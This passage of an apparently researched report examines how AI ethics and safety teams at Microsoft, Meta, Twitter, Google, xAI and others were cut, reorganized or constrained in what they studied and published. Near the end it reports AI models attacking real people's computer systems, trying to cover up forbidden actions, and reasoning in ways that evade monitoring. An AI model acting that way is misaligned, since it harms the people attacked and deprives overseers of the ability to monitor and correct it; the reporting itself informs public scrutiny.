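| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | 20 to 24 | Advised product teams | Unclear | Meta planned to reassign most, with no guarantee for the rest |
| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | November 2022 | Unclear | Engineering | The company's losses | Twitter dismissed all but one |
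| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about seven at the end | AI organization | Pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly | Most moved to other teams; fewer than 10 lost their jobs |
| Twitch, responsible AI | March 2023 | Unclear | Probably product | The economy | Twitch dismissed at least some |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Unclear | Began in the AI division | More focus on generative AI | Most joined the generative AI product group, others AI infrastructure |
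| Meta, privacy and risk reviewers | October 2025 | More than 100 jobs cut | Compliance | Automation | Meta dismissed them |
| xAI, safety staff | By February 2026 | Unclear | Research | Speed; safety as everyone's job | Disputed |

Meta's Responsible Innovation team started in 2018 and consisted of engineers and ethics experts, according to Fortune (2022). When Meta closed the team, the company said it was still committed to the team's goals.

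Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed the ethics team about a week later. He tweeted that he had no choice because the company was losing over $4 million a day. The team had fixed a bias in Twitter's photo-cropping tool, which appeared to favor white faces, according to a Financial Times article that Creatori di Futuro republished. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had worried about the change of owner because, she said, people misunderstood such work as part of a "woke liberal agenda, versus actually being scientific work" (Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

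Twitch closed its team the year after setting it up and blamed the economy. Women and people of color had long complained of harassment on the site, and critics said its recommendation algorithms made the problem worse (Nelson, 2023, *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*).

The xAI case is the least certain. Two anonymous former employees of Musk's AI company told The Verge in February 2026 that it had stopped working on safety. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one said, according to the copy of the article in aggregoctt's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. Musk said that some recent departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He answered the criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). That hardly contradicts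 the former employees, since he was defending the lack of a separate safety department.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked inside the AI organization, close to the people who built the products. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's principles, but product teams often couldn't tell how to apply them. Ethics and Society showed them how, and made rules "in areas where there were none", a former member said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harm a product might cause.

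In October 2022 a reorganization reduced the team to about seven people. In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president of AI, said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast. He said much of the team would move to other parts of the organization as a result.

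One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team had always worried about the company's effects on society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He said the pressures remained the same, and that the employee could probably be thankful not to see what he saw. But he denied that the team was going away, saying it was "evolving" and that the central hub would hand over its responsibilities to the product teams.

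Most members took other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed on the team found they were too few to carry out their plans. They had been examining the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products, including in a memo about the Bing Image Creator. On March 6, 2023, Montgomery called them to an online meeting for a "business critical update" and told them Microsoft was closing the team after all.

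Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said it had spent six years adding people to product teams and the Office of Responsible AI to put its principles into practice. In a second statement, Microsoft said that growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). According to a copy of a Washington Post article on Prasashan, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that fewer than 10 people had lost their jobs and that "hundreds" still did this kind of work.

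Shaw may well have been right, since a company can close a team of seven in the same year it hires 50 specialists for its product groups. But Microsoft gave no yearly figures, and "hundreds" could include engineers who spend an hour a week on the subject.

Even at $400,000 each, cutting seven people would have saved Microsoft only $2.8 million a year. The company had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. For an executive who thought the team might delay a launch by a single day, avoiding that delay was therefore a stronger financial reason to close it than saving on salaries.

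It is less clear that speed was the reason for the final closure. *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023) gives that reason, but Montgomery offered it in October, when he was talking about the transfers. By March, Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs, and a team of seven was easy to eliminate, especially after executives had announced that product teams would take over much of its work.

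### Why the Office of Responsible AI survived

The Office of Responsible AI survived the same layoffs, and Microsoft said it had increased the office's "scale and scope". The office was part of legal and corporate affairs, and it wrote rules, reviewed sensitive uses of AI and argued for public policies. Ethics and Society worked closer to the engineers but was cut, which suggests that being close to engineers did not protect a team.

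Two years before Musk dismissed Twitter's ethics team, the team had also left what TechPoint calls the company's "research silo" to work alongside product teams.

The two Microsoft teams may have fared differently because different people controlled them. Montgomery, who was under orders to deliver OpenAI's models, could also decide what happened to Ethics and Society. The office answered to the company's lawyers, who had no models to ship and had a use for its rulebook. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and a company can show a rulebook to regulators and corporate customers. The office's work was also harder to divide among product teams than the work of ethicists, because a company wants all its teams to follow the same rules.

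Microsoft moved most members of Ethics and Society even closer to the engineers, and those people kept their jobs. Working near engineers seems to have helped the individuals, whose skills product teams could use, but not to have helped the team survive. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that relying on specialists in product groups without the central team was "probably not long-term stable".

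Teams in legal or compliance departments can be cut too. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs among its privacy and risk reviewers as it automated the review process, even though they worked under a compliance executive and the law required some of their reviews. Most of the people dismissed reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025).

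A comparison of two teams at one company can't establish a rule, and Microsoft's executives may have thought the office did better work. But the cases suggest that the prediction that product teams protect useful safety staff is too simple. A product executive has much more use for someone who fixes faults than for an independent group that might find more of them the week before a launch.

### What each outcome does to the work

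Headline writers tend to use "disbanded" for anything from firing a whole team to reassigning its members. These changes harm the team's work in different ways.

Dismissing a team does the most immediate damage. Twitter could keep the team's code and documents, but its engineers could no longer ask why the team had changed the cropping tool or which fixes had failed. Unfinished audits stop unless someone else has the time and knowledge to take them over. Other reviewers may also become more careful about unwelcome findings after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, even if the findings didn't cause the dismissals.

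A transfer keeps the team together under a new manager, as when Google moved its responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs. Members can continue unfinished studies right away, using the same methods. The effects come later, when the new manager sets goals and decides on promotions.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and reassigned its members. Most joined the generative AI product group and others went to AI infrastructure, a company spokesperson confirmed in a CNBC story that appears on Newsio as *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Some members had lost their jobs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

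Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the former members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Some of them may have done more useful work in their new jobs, closer to the developers. But, as at OpenAI, specialists in separate teams may miss a problem that they would have noticed together. For example, two former teammates might each record a minor fault with the same dialect, one in a chatbot and the other in an advertising tool, without realizing that both faults came from training data the products shared.

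*硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an essay from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives a harsher account of the breakup of Meta's team. It says that ethics reviews at Meta had become a rubber stamp, and that Chloé Bakalar, a political philosopher on the team, left for OpenAI because of this. Tencent competes with both companies, and the explanation may not be Bakalar's own.

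After Twitch closed its team and divided up the staff, it made every team that worked on AI products accountable for bias, a person familiar with the change told the Financial Times. Musk took a similar approach at xAI. He pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team and claimed that they made the safest cars and rockets.

Making every engineer responsible for safety has some merit, because engineers who leave it to a distant department may stop thinking about it. But outsiders do part of the checking in the car and rocket industries, where US authorities crash-test cars and license launches. Making everyone responsible also doesn't give anyone the time to run a test or the authority to act on the result. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety in its Grok chatbot. He says xAI fired him in September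 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his account is accurate, xAI fired an engineer who treated safety as his job. The court has not decided the case.

A team can also lose its leader while keeping the rest of its staff. The leader is usually the one who can get a meeting with the chief executive and who argues for the team's budget and computing power. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). By then half of the company's 12 founders had gone. When Bakalar left OpenAI that July, the company praised her work but said it would no longer have a single head of ethics, according to 波波夫. Her work included studying how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious.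 Other staff can study these questions, but nobody has the job of raising them with executives.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Responsible AI at Facebook since 2018, left the company in 2021, two years before Meta broke up the team. His departure may have weakened the team, but leaders also leave because they see a company losing interest, so the order of events alone doesn't show that his leaving contributed to the breakup.

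A team can be reorganized first and laid off later. Microsoft split up its Ethics and Society team in October 2022 and laid off the remaining members five months later. The reorganization made the layoffs easier, because a company can close a team of seven with much less disruption than a team of 30, and can say that other employees already do the team's work.

### Ethics teams and the overall layoff rate

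Ethics staff accounted for dozens of the tens of thousands of layoffs at large technology companies, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. But the companies employed few ethics staff to begin with, so the small number doesn't show that their jobs were safe. It is fairer to compare the share of ethics staff who lost their jobs with the share of all employees who did.

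| Company | Ethics team | Company as a whole | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, from November 2022 | All but one person dismissed | About half at first, about three-quarters by March 2023 | Trust and safety lost 15% in the first round; the diversity team shrank from 30 people to two |
| Meta, late 2022 | Responsible Innovation closed, with most members due for reassignment | 13% | A 50-person machine-learning research team lost everyone |
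| Microsoft, early 2023 | The last seven or so lost their team | Less than 5% | Two teams in virtual and mixed reality closed |
| Twitch, March 2023 | Team closed | Just over 400 people; share unclear | About 15% of the staff who monitored abuse lost their jobs |

Twitter clearly cut its ethics team more heavily than its workforce as a whole, but it did the same to some other teams that brought in no revenue. The diversity team lost 93% of its people, according to Butler's *Big Tech layoffs are hitting diversity and inclusion jobs hard*. In a protest against the layoffs, Amnesty International USA (2022) noted that Twitter had reportedly dismissed its human rights team in the same week.

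Trust and safety did much better at first. It lost 15% of its staff while the company lost about half, according to a CNBC report quoted in Raw Story's *Fact checking on social media is becoming a thing of the past*. Advertisers don't want their ads next to abuse, so this department could more easily show that it protected revenue. But in January 2023 Twitter cut the department further, including its head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region (Fortune, 2023). The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* says Twitter eventually fired 80% of its trust and safety engineers, which is close to the rate for the whole company.

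Microsoft closed an entire seven-person team while cutting less than 5% of its workforce. Of the 30 people on the team in 2020, about a quarter lost their jobs in the final round. That is still around five times the company's rate, though some of the 30 may have left voluntarily before the reorganization. Microsoft also closed entire product teams, including AltspaceVR, which ran a virtual-reality meeting place.

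Meta also cut staff whose work was closely tied to engineering. In November 2022 it dismissed a research team called Probability, whose 50 members worked on subjects such as ranking, recommendations and AI for chip design, according to VentureBeat. By contrast, when Meta closed Responsible Innovation two months earlier, it intended to find most of the team's members other work.

The later cases are harder to compare. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta laid off 600 people in its AI division in the same week of October 2025 that it cut its risk reviewers. Together, these cuts came to just under 1% of Meta's roughly 76,000 employees. Without the size of the risk department, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers fared worse than AI researchers. Layoffs also reached people working on a product that customers used. Musk's AI group, by then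 part of SpaceX, later laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

A more basic flaw in these comparisons is that their ethics teams are known mainly for having closed. If a company cuts 5% of its staff by closing whole teams, some teams lose everyone and most lose nobody. Comparing any closed team with the company average would then show a loss rate 20 times as high, whatever the team worked on.

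A fair test of whether executives singled out ethics teams would start with every such team that existed in 2022. The three closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch all involved dismissals. Suppose every company had cut 10% of its staff by closing teams at random. If the industry had 30 ethics teams, we would expect three closures. If it had only six, the chance of three or more would be less than 2%, and it would be reasonable to suspect that executives had targeted them. The real number of teams is unknown, and companies don't close teams at random, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

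### What nobody has counted

Teams that survive layoffs rarely make the news. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI did, because reporters needed to explain what was left after the company closed its Ethics and Society team. Dozens of similar teams at banks, software companies and AI developers may have kept all their staff in 2023. If they did, counting them would make the closures look less typical.

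Unreported cuts would have the opposite effect. Many of these cuts became public through leaks or through the people who lost their jobs. Gizmodo learned from tweets by members of Twitter's ethics team that they had been cut. Microsoft reduced Ethics and Society to seven people in October 2022, but Platformer didn't publish the recording until March, after the company had closed the team. If Microsoft had kept those seven people, the larger reduction might never have become public.

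Companies can also shrink this work without dismissing anyone, by letting contracts expire or leaving posts empty when people resign. This seems to have happened with many of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertise. Lisa Talia Moretti, an AI ethicist in Britain, found in October 2024 that jobs in her field had suddenly become scarce, according to The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025).

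Each company could settle most of this by publishing four numbers a year: how many people it employed on safety work in January, and how many of them it hired, moved and dismissed that year. Microsoft would have had the most to gain from doing so in 2023. If it had moved its ethicists into product teams and hired more, the figures would have been a better defense than its two statements.

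## What the teams study and what they may publish

A safety team can survive layoffs and still study the wrong things. Outsiders are less likely to notice this than a team's closure, because a team that never investigates a harm leaves no ignored memo about it for a journalist to find.

### How reputation affects the choice of projects

Suppose a company judges its ethics team by how much bad publicity it prevents, and the team has time for one project this quarter. The company's translation tool sometimes inserts an insult after the name of one nationality. Its hiring tool may score women lower than men. People who use its chatbot at work may gradually stop checking its answers, some of which are wrong.

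The insult is an easy choice because anyone can post a screenshot of it, an engineer can probably fix it in days, and the team can show its manager the tool before and after. The hiring tool is nearly as attractive, because sex discrimination in hiring is illegal and the team can show progress with one number, the gap between men's and women's scores. The chatbot problem may be the most harmful of the three, but studying it would take months. No reporter is asking about it, and when a user passes on a wrong answer, the mistake looks like the user's own. The obvious remedies, such as frequent warnings, would also make people use the chatbot less.

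If the manager praises work on the other two problems, the staff will propose more projects like those instead of the chatbot study, even if nobody forbids it. This pressure affects which faults the team looks for, so it acts earlier than what Ahlawat and colleagues called "minimum viable ethics", which limits the faults a company fixes.

Speculative harms can also get studied under this system if they are in the news. A legislator may ask at a hearing whether a model could help design a pathogen, and the company will want test results to cite. So a team that protects a company's reputation won't always put present harms before future ones. It will tend to study what outsiders already worry about, and it has little reason to raise new concerns, especially about faults in whatever makes the product profitable.

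### The Bing Image Creator memo

Staff sometimes use the language of reputation themselves. In 2022 Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which the company later closed, examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn text into pictures. In a memo obtained by Platformer, the team wrote that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could copy an artist's style in seconds, and the artist might lose income.

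The memo mentioned the damage to artists, but its request for action described the risk of complaints and bad press as "significant enough to require redress before it damages Microsoft's brand".

They proposed that Microsoft either block prompts that named living artists or create a marketplace where a search for an artist's name would show that artist's own work for sale. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a handful of countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had also prompted more work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. A list of those changes would settle most of the disagreement.

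Describing the harm as brand damage affects what counts as a solution. If the problem is that artists lose work, a solution has to protect their work, whereas a sympathetic press statement might be enough if the problem is their complaints. The authors clearly wanted to protect the artists, but an executive could accept their argument about the brand and still decide the brand would survive a few complaints.

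Neither of these fixes dealt with how OpenAI had trained the model. The staff wrote that few artists had probably agreed to let their work be used as training data. Microsoft was in a hurry to get OpenAI's models to customers. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a competing image generator, and accused it of using more than 12 million Getty pictures without permission.

The Ethics and Society team worked close to the engineers, but its staff still appealed to the company's reputation when making their case, so the reporting line isn't the only reason teams do this. They also have to persuade executives, and they learn which arguments executives listen to.

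### Facebook's turn to bias

Facebook's Responsible AI team also worked on the technical side of the company. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Karen Hao, 2021) reports how the chief executive's political worries changed the team's work.

The team began in April 2018, soon after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to study the effects of the company's algorithms on society. Candela started with five people and could choose what to study. One early proposal was to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them. Members also hoped the team would eventually be able to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But its ideas did not help Facebook grow, and it received little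 money.

In late August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook and other companies of bias against conservatives. About three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg met Candela for the first time since the team began. He wanted to know what Candela had learned about bias in AI and how to remove it from the models that moderate posts. Bias became the team's top priority, and Candela got more money and staff. The team developed Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare how accurate a model is for different groups, such as speakers with different accents.

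Facebook had good reasons to do this work. It was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias. A few months later the US housing department accused it of using traits such as race to decide who saw housing ads. Schroepfer also expected Congress to pass laws against discrimination by algorithms. Bias was measurable and in the news, and Facebook could reduce it without changing how it kept users on the site.

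Reducing polarization threatened Facebook's core product. A task force set up in 2017 had found that maximizing engagement, such as likes, comments and shares, was associated with political polarization, and that reducing polarization would lower engagement. Its members admitted that some of their proposals were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals did not move forward, and the task force disbanded. A former researcher told Hao that his team had also proposed showing fewer gloomy posts to users who seemed depressed, and that the leadership hesitated. Facebook said it could find no documentation of this proposal. Pay and performance reviews depended on finishing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance.

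Facebook disputed that it had worked on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation. A spokesperson said it set up the team because this was "the right thing to do". The company also said that several teams with the right expertise shared the work on how ranking affects misinformation. Candela said his team couldn't study everything.

This defense is reasonable if another team had the job. Facebook had many engineers building AI to find harmful posts and show them to fewer people. But Hao went through the company's list of its other efforts against misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to spread less misinformation.

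Her account of Facebook's motives relies partly on anonymous former employees, and the company didn't let her interview Zuckerberg. The sequence of events is better supported. Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, confirmed that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work on bias. The team got more money once its subject matched the leadership's worries, so the larger budget didn't show that it had more freedom.

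The concern about bias also made it harder to remove misinformation. Suppose conservatives and liberals each write 1,000 posts about vaccines, and 60 of the conservative posts and 30 of the liberal ones contain false medical claims. A perfect detector would flag exactly those posts. Under the Responsible AI team's guidelines, this would be fair because the detector treats equally false posts the same way. But members of Joel Kaplan's public policy team took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. To satisfy them, the detector would have to ignore 30 false conservative posts or flag 30 harmless liberal ones.

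These figures are invented, but the former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff had once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Facebook denied that such interventions were a pattern and would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

Even on bias, the team had limited influence. Product teams didn't have to use Fairness Flow, and Facebook still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth.

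### Timnit Gebru's paper and departure

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, described in Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* how the team used publishing to influence the company. When it couldn't influence Google from within, it would sometimes publish a paper, which would get attention, "and then that goes back and changes things internally". A company that controls what its researchers publish can therefore reduce their influence over its products.

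In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors, some of them from outside Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes a draft, which covers the energy that training consumes, abusive language in datasets too large for anyone to check, the neglect of other kinds of research, and how easily fluent text can fool people. Google's search engine already used one such model, BERT. In Gebru's performance review that spring, Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, had suggested that she help colleagues develop large language models in line with the company's AI principles.

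Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research, told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She wrote that if Google refused, she would work out a date to leave. On December 2 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

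Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' emails. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers a day's notice when the company required two weeks, and that they had ignored recent research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing, and that for two months they had only asked her for updates. She had also sent the paper to more than 30 researchers. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she could not know who had written it.

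Dean's point about the deadline is weak. In a letter defending Gebru, a group of Google employees cited internal data showing that most reviews took place just before a deadline and 41% after it. His criticism of the content is stronger, because a survey of risks should cover research that makes them look smaller. But the draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on reducing costs and measuring bias. Emily Bender, a linguistics professor and co-author, said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper, so the demand for a retraction suggests that Google had other objections.

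The dispute was also about an email Gebru had sent to an internal group for women and their allies. In it, she told them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held the leadership accountable. Google reportedly considered the email inappropriate for a manager.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had lost access to her email the month before, after searching company correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to private accounts. Google did not cite a dispute over research, though Mitchell had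 publicly accused the company of censorship two months earlier.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

Mitchell made that accusation in a Reuters report, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Google already checked papers for trade secrets. In 2020 it also began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain topics. There were dozens of these, including China, the oil industry, COVID-19, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google said on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

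This review could influence what researchers choose to study as well as how they word their finished papers. A researcher who wants to test YouTube's recommendations for bias has to consult people whose job is to keep the company out of trouble, while a colleague who studies bias in a public collection of photographs may not have to. Even if nobody refuses permission, the second researcher will probably finish sooner, which matters for promotion.

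Gebru's team had already experienced such a delay. In the spring of 2020, she wanted to study whether pedestrians' skin tone affected how well self-driving cars detected them. She planned to use a public dataset from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to talk to Waymo first. Waymo's employees asked why the researchers were interested in skin color and what they would do with the results, and the meetings went on for months. Waymo said it wanted the conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". The study went ahead, but Waymo would decide whether the researchers could publish it.

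According to Reuters, Google asked the authors on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about systems that recommend content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. In the draft, they warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. In the published version, they wrote that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed all references to Google's products. Another paper's authors toned down a remark about mistakes in Google Translate.

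The remaining case is less troubling than the paper on recommendations, where the edits replaced a warning with a statement about benefits. Researchers had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they removed a passage on possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law, but they published the finding, so other researchers could still learn about the fault. A company can also fairly object to its computer scientists giving legal opinions.

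Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Dean had said earlier that the company supported ethics research and that it had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. So Google was not suppressing all research on the subject, but the total doesn't show how many of those papers examined Google's own products.

In February 2021 Google managers told a staff meeting that a questionnaire would assess the risk of each project and that most papers would not need extra vetting, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). But that month Dean also gave lawyers a permanent role in decisions about sensitive research, and told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he wanted them to discuss existing techniques and didn't expect them to invent new ones. The request seems fair, but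 it could make it harder to publish a paper on a harm that nobody yet knows how to fix.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in 2025 about its economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing WIRED. At least one other team member had left. Four sources said OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the negative effects of AI. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) includes the company's response that it had only expanded the team's scope.

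The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Google, where Reuters could compare a draft with the published paper. When a company is slow to approve a study, or never starts it, there are no edits to examine. OpenAI's answer could also be true without settling the question, because a team with a wider scope can study both the benefits of AI and the job losses but may then publish mostly on the benefits.

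While at OpenAI, Cunningham co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. Such a study is fairly safe to publish, but a forecast that AI will eliminate jobs is more awkward for a company that sells AI to employers and lobbies governments. He now studies AI capabilities at METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach. By October 2026, the dispute had moved from papers to conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that month, and one of them attributed his firing to his contact with METR.

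AI companies do publish some unflattering findings about their main products. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on its *Alignment* page about unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. It also disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

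Concern for reputation may even encourage such disclosures. Governments and other researchers have come to expect them, so silence could look worse than a bad result. A report that a model is hard to control also implies that the model is powerful, while a finding about biased ads or lost jobs does not. Still, nobody outside the companies knows which results they have withheld.

### Research teams also turn to short-term work

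Safety teams can narrow their work for reasons that have little to do with publicity. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model instead of judging it only by its answers. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to break a model into parts that people can understand, then explain how those parts produce its behavior. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

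One of Lindsey's reasons is that the usual ways of catching bad behavior are becoming less effective. If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, people who read its output will miss more and will need tools that inspect its internal activity directly. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

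Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. It gave up on reverse-engineering whole models and chose practical problems where it could measure progress, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A five-year project is harder to justify under an 18-month horizon, whether a scientist or a communications director is asking for quick results. Both teams may regret these decisions if future models turn out to be safe only when people understand them thoroughly. Anthropic's team has kept some basic research, which reduces that risk.

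Facebook made bias its priority only when a political accusation threatened the company, whereas Lindsey's team would need better monitoring tools even if no reporter ever wrote about Claude. One way to test a team's priorities is to ask whether a project would keep its funding after the press lost interest.

What the work might uncover also matters. Anthropic's researchers are investigating why the company's main product misbehaved, and the answer could be that Anthropic trained it badly. Facebook's team measured bias, but its mandate excluded the ranking system, which did more to keep users on the site.

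But the two motives can overlap. Lindsey says one reason for the shift is to communicate clearly with the public about the causes of misbehavior, and a company whose model has attacked real systems would obviously want a good public explanation. His account also comes from the team itself. A better test will be whether Anthropic publishes findings that one of its own decisions was to blame for a model's misbehavior.

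### When a reputational argument gets a fault fixed

Companies can fund useful work for poor reasons. Facebook was probably worried about Republican anger when it gave Candela more people, but engineers got a tool that could reveal, for example, that a speech-recognition model failed on certain accents. After the outcry over Gebru, Google promised to change its research reviews and tied executives' pay to diversity and inclusion efforts. The practitioners used the same kind of pressure before any scandal when they asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out.

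The argument seems to work best when outsiders could easily discover the harm and blame the company for it, and when fixing the problem would hurt the company less than the embarrassment would. It therefore seems more likely to work for an insulting translation than for a ranking system that gradually makes people's political views more extreme, because the ranking system's harm is hard to trace and fixing it would reduce engagement.

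Executives may also settle for something that only looks like a fix. After several people livestreamed their suicides, Facebook's leaders pushed for a model that would analyze viewers' comments and alert trained reviewers, who could ask emergency services to check on the person. The project needed no change to the ranking system, had hardly any effect on engagement and helped fend off bad press. The former researcher called it "more of a PR stunt" because he doubted that a model could predict a suicide within seconds. Facebook disagreed, saying the team had since identified users at risk and increased the number of checks. But it didn't publish how accurate the predictions were or how many checks involved real emergencies.

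Safety staff can reduce this risk by asking the company to measure the harm as well as fix it. For example, along with their warning about the brand, Microsoft's ethicists could have asked the company to test, before launch and after every change, how often Bing Image Creator produced a convincing copy of a living artist's work.

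## What happens when the work is renamed

Renaming a team can change its work, even though the team keeps the same boss and the same power, if any, to stop a launch. Outsiders use the name to decide whether to support the team, and staff use it to decide whether a project is their job.

In early 2025, a word could put US research at risk. The Washington Post reported in February that staff at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, were searching thousands of projects for words linked to diversity programs. Their search terms included forms of "bias", which statisticians use for any systematic error, such as a thermometer always reading two degrees too high.

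### AI ethics and diversity programs

AI ethics and diversity work did overlap. Fairness researchers often study whether a product works worse for women or for Black users. Google's ethics reviewers included experts in racial justice, and the company responded to the outcry over Timnit Gebru partly with promises about diversity. In 2024 its image tool drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, which gave critics an example that was easy to show people.

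Donald Trump ended the federal government's diversity programs when he returned to office in January 2025. Within days he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July he signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limited agencies to buying language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and gave the false historical pictures as an example. His AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from a voluntary guide to AI risk that many companies use.

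The complaint about the pictures was reasonable, because the tool depicted the Founding Fathers inaccurately. But a test of whether a hiring tool scores women lower than men is also called fairness work, and it checks for sex discrimination that has been illegal in the United States since 1964.

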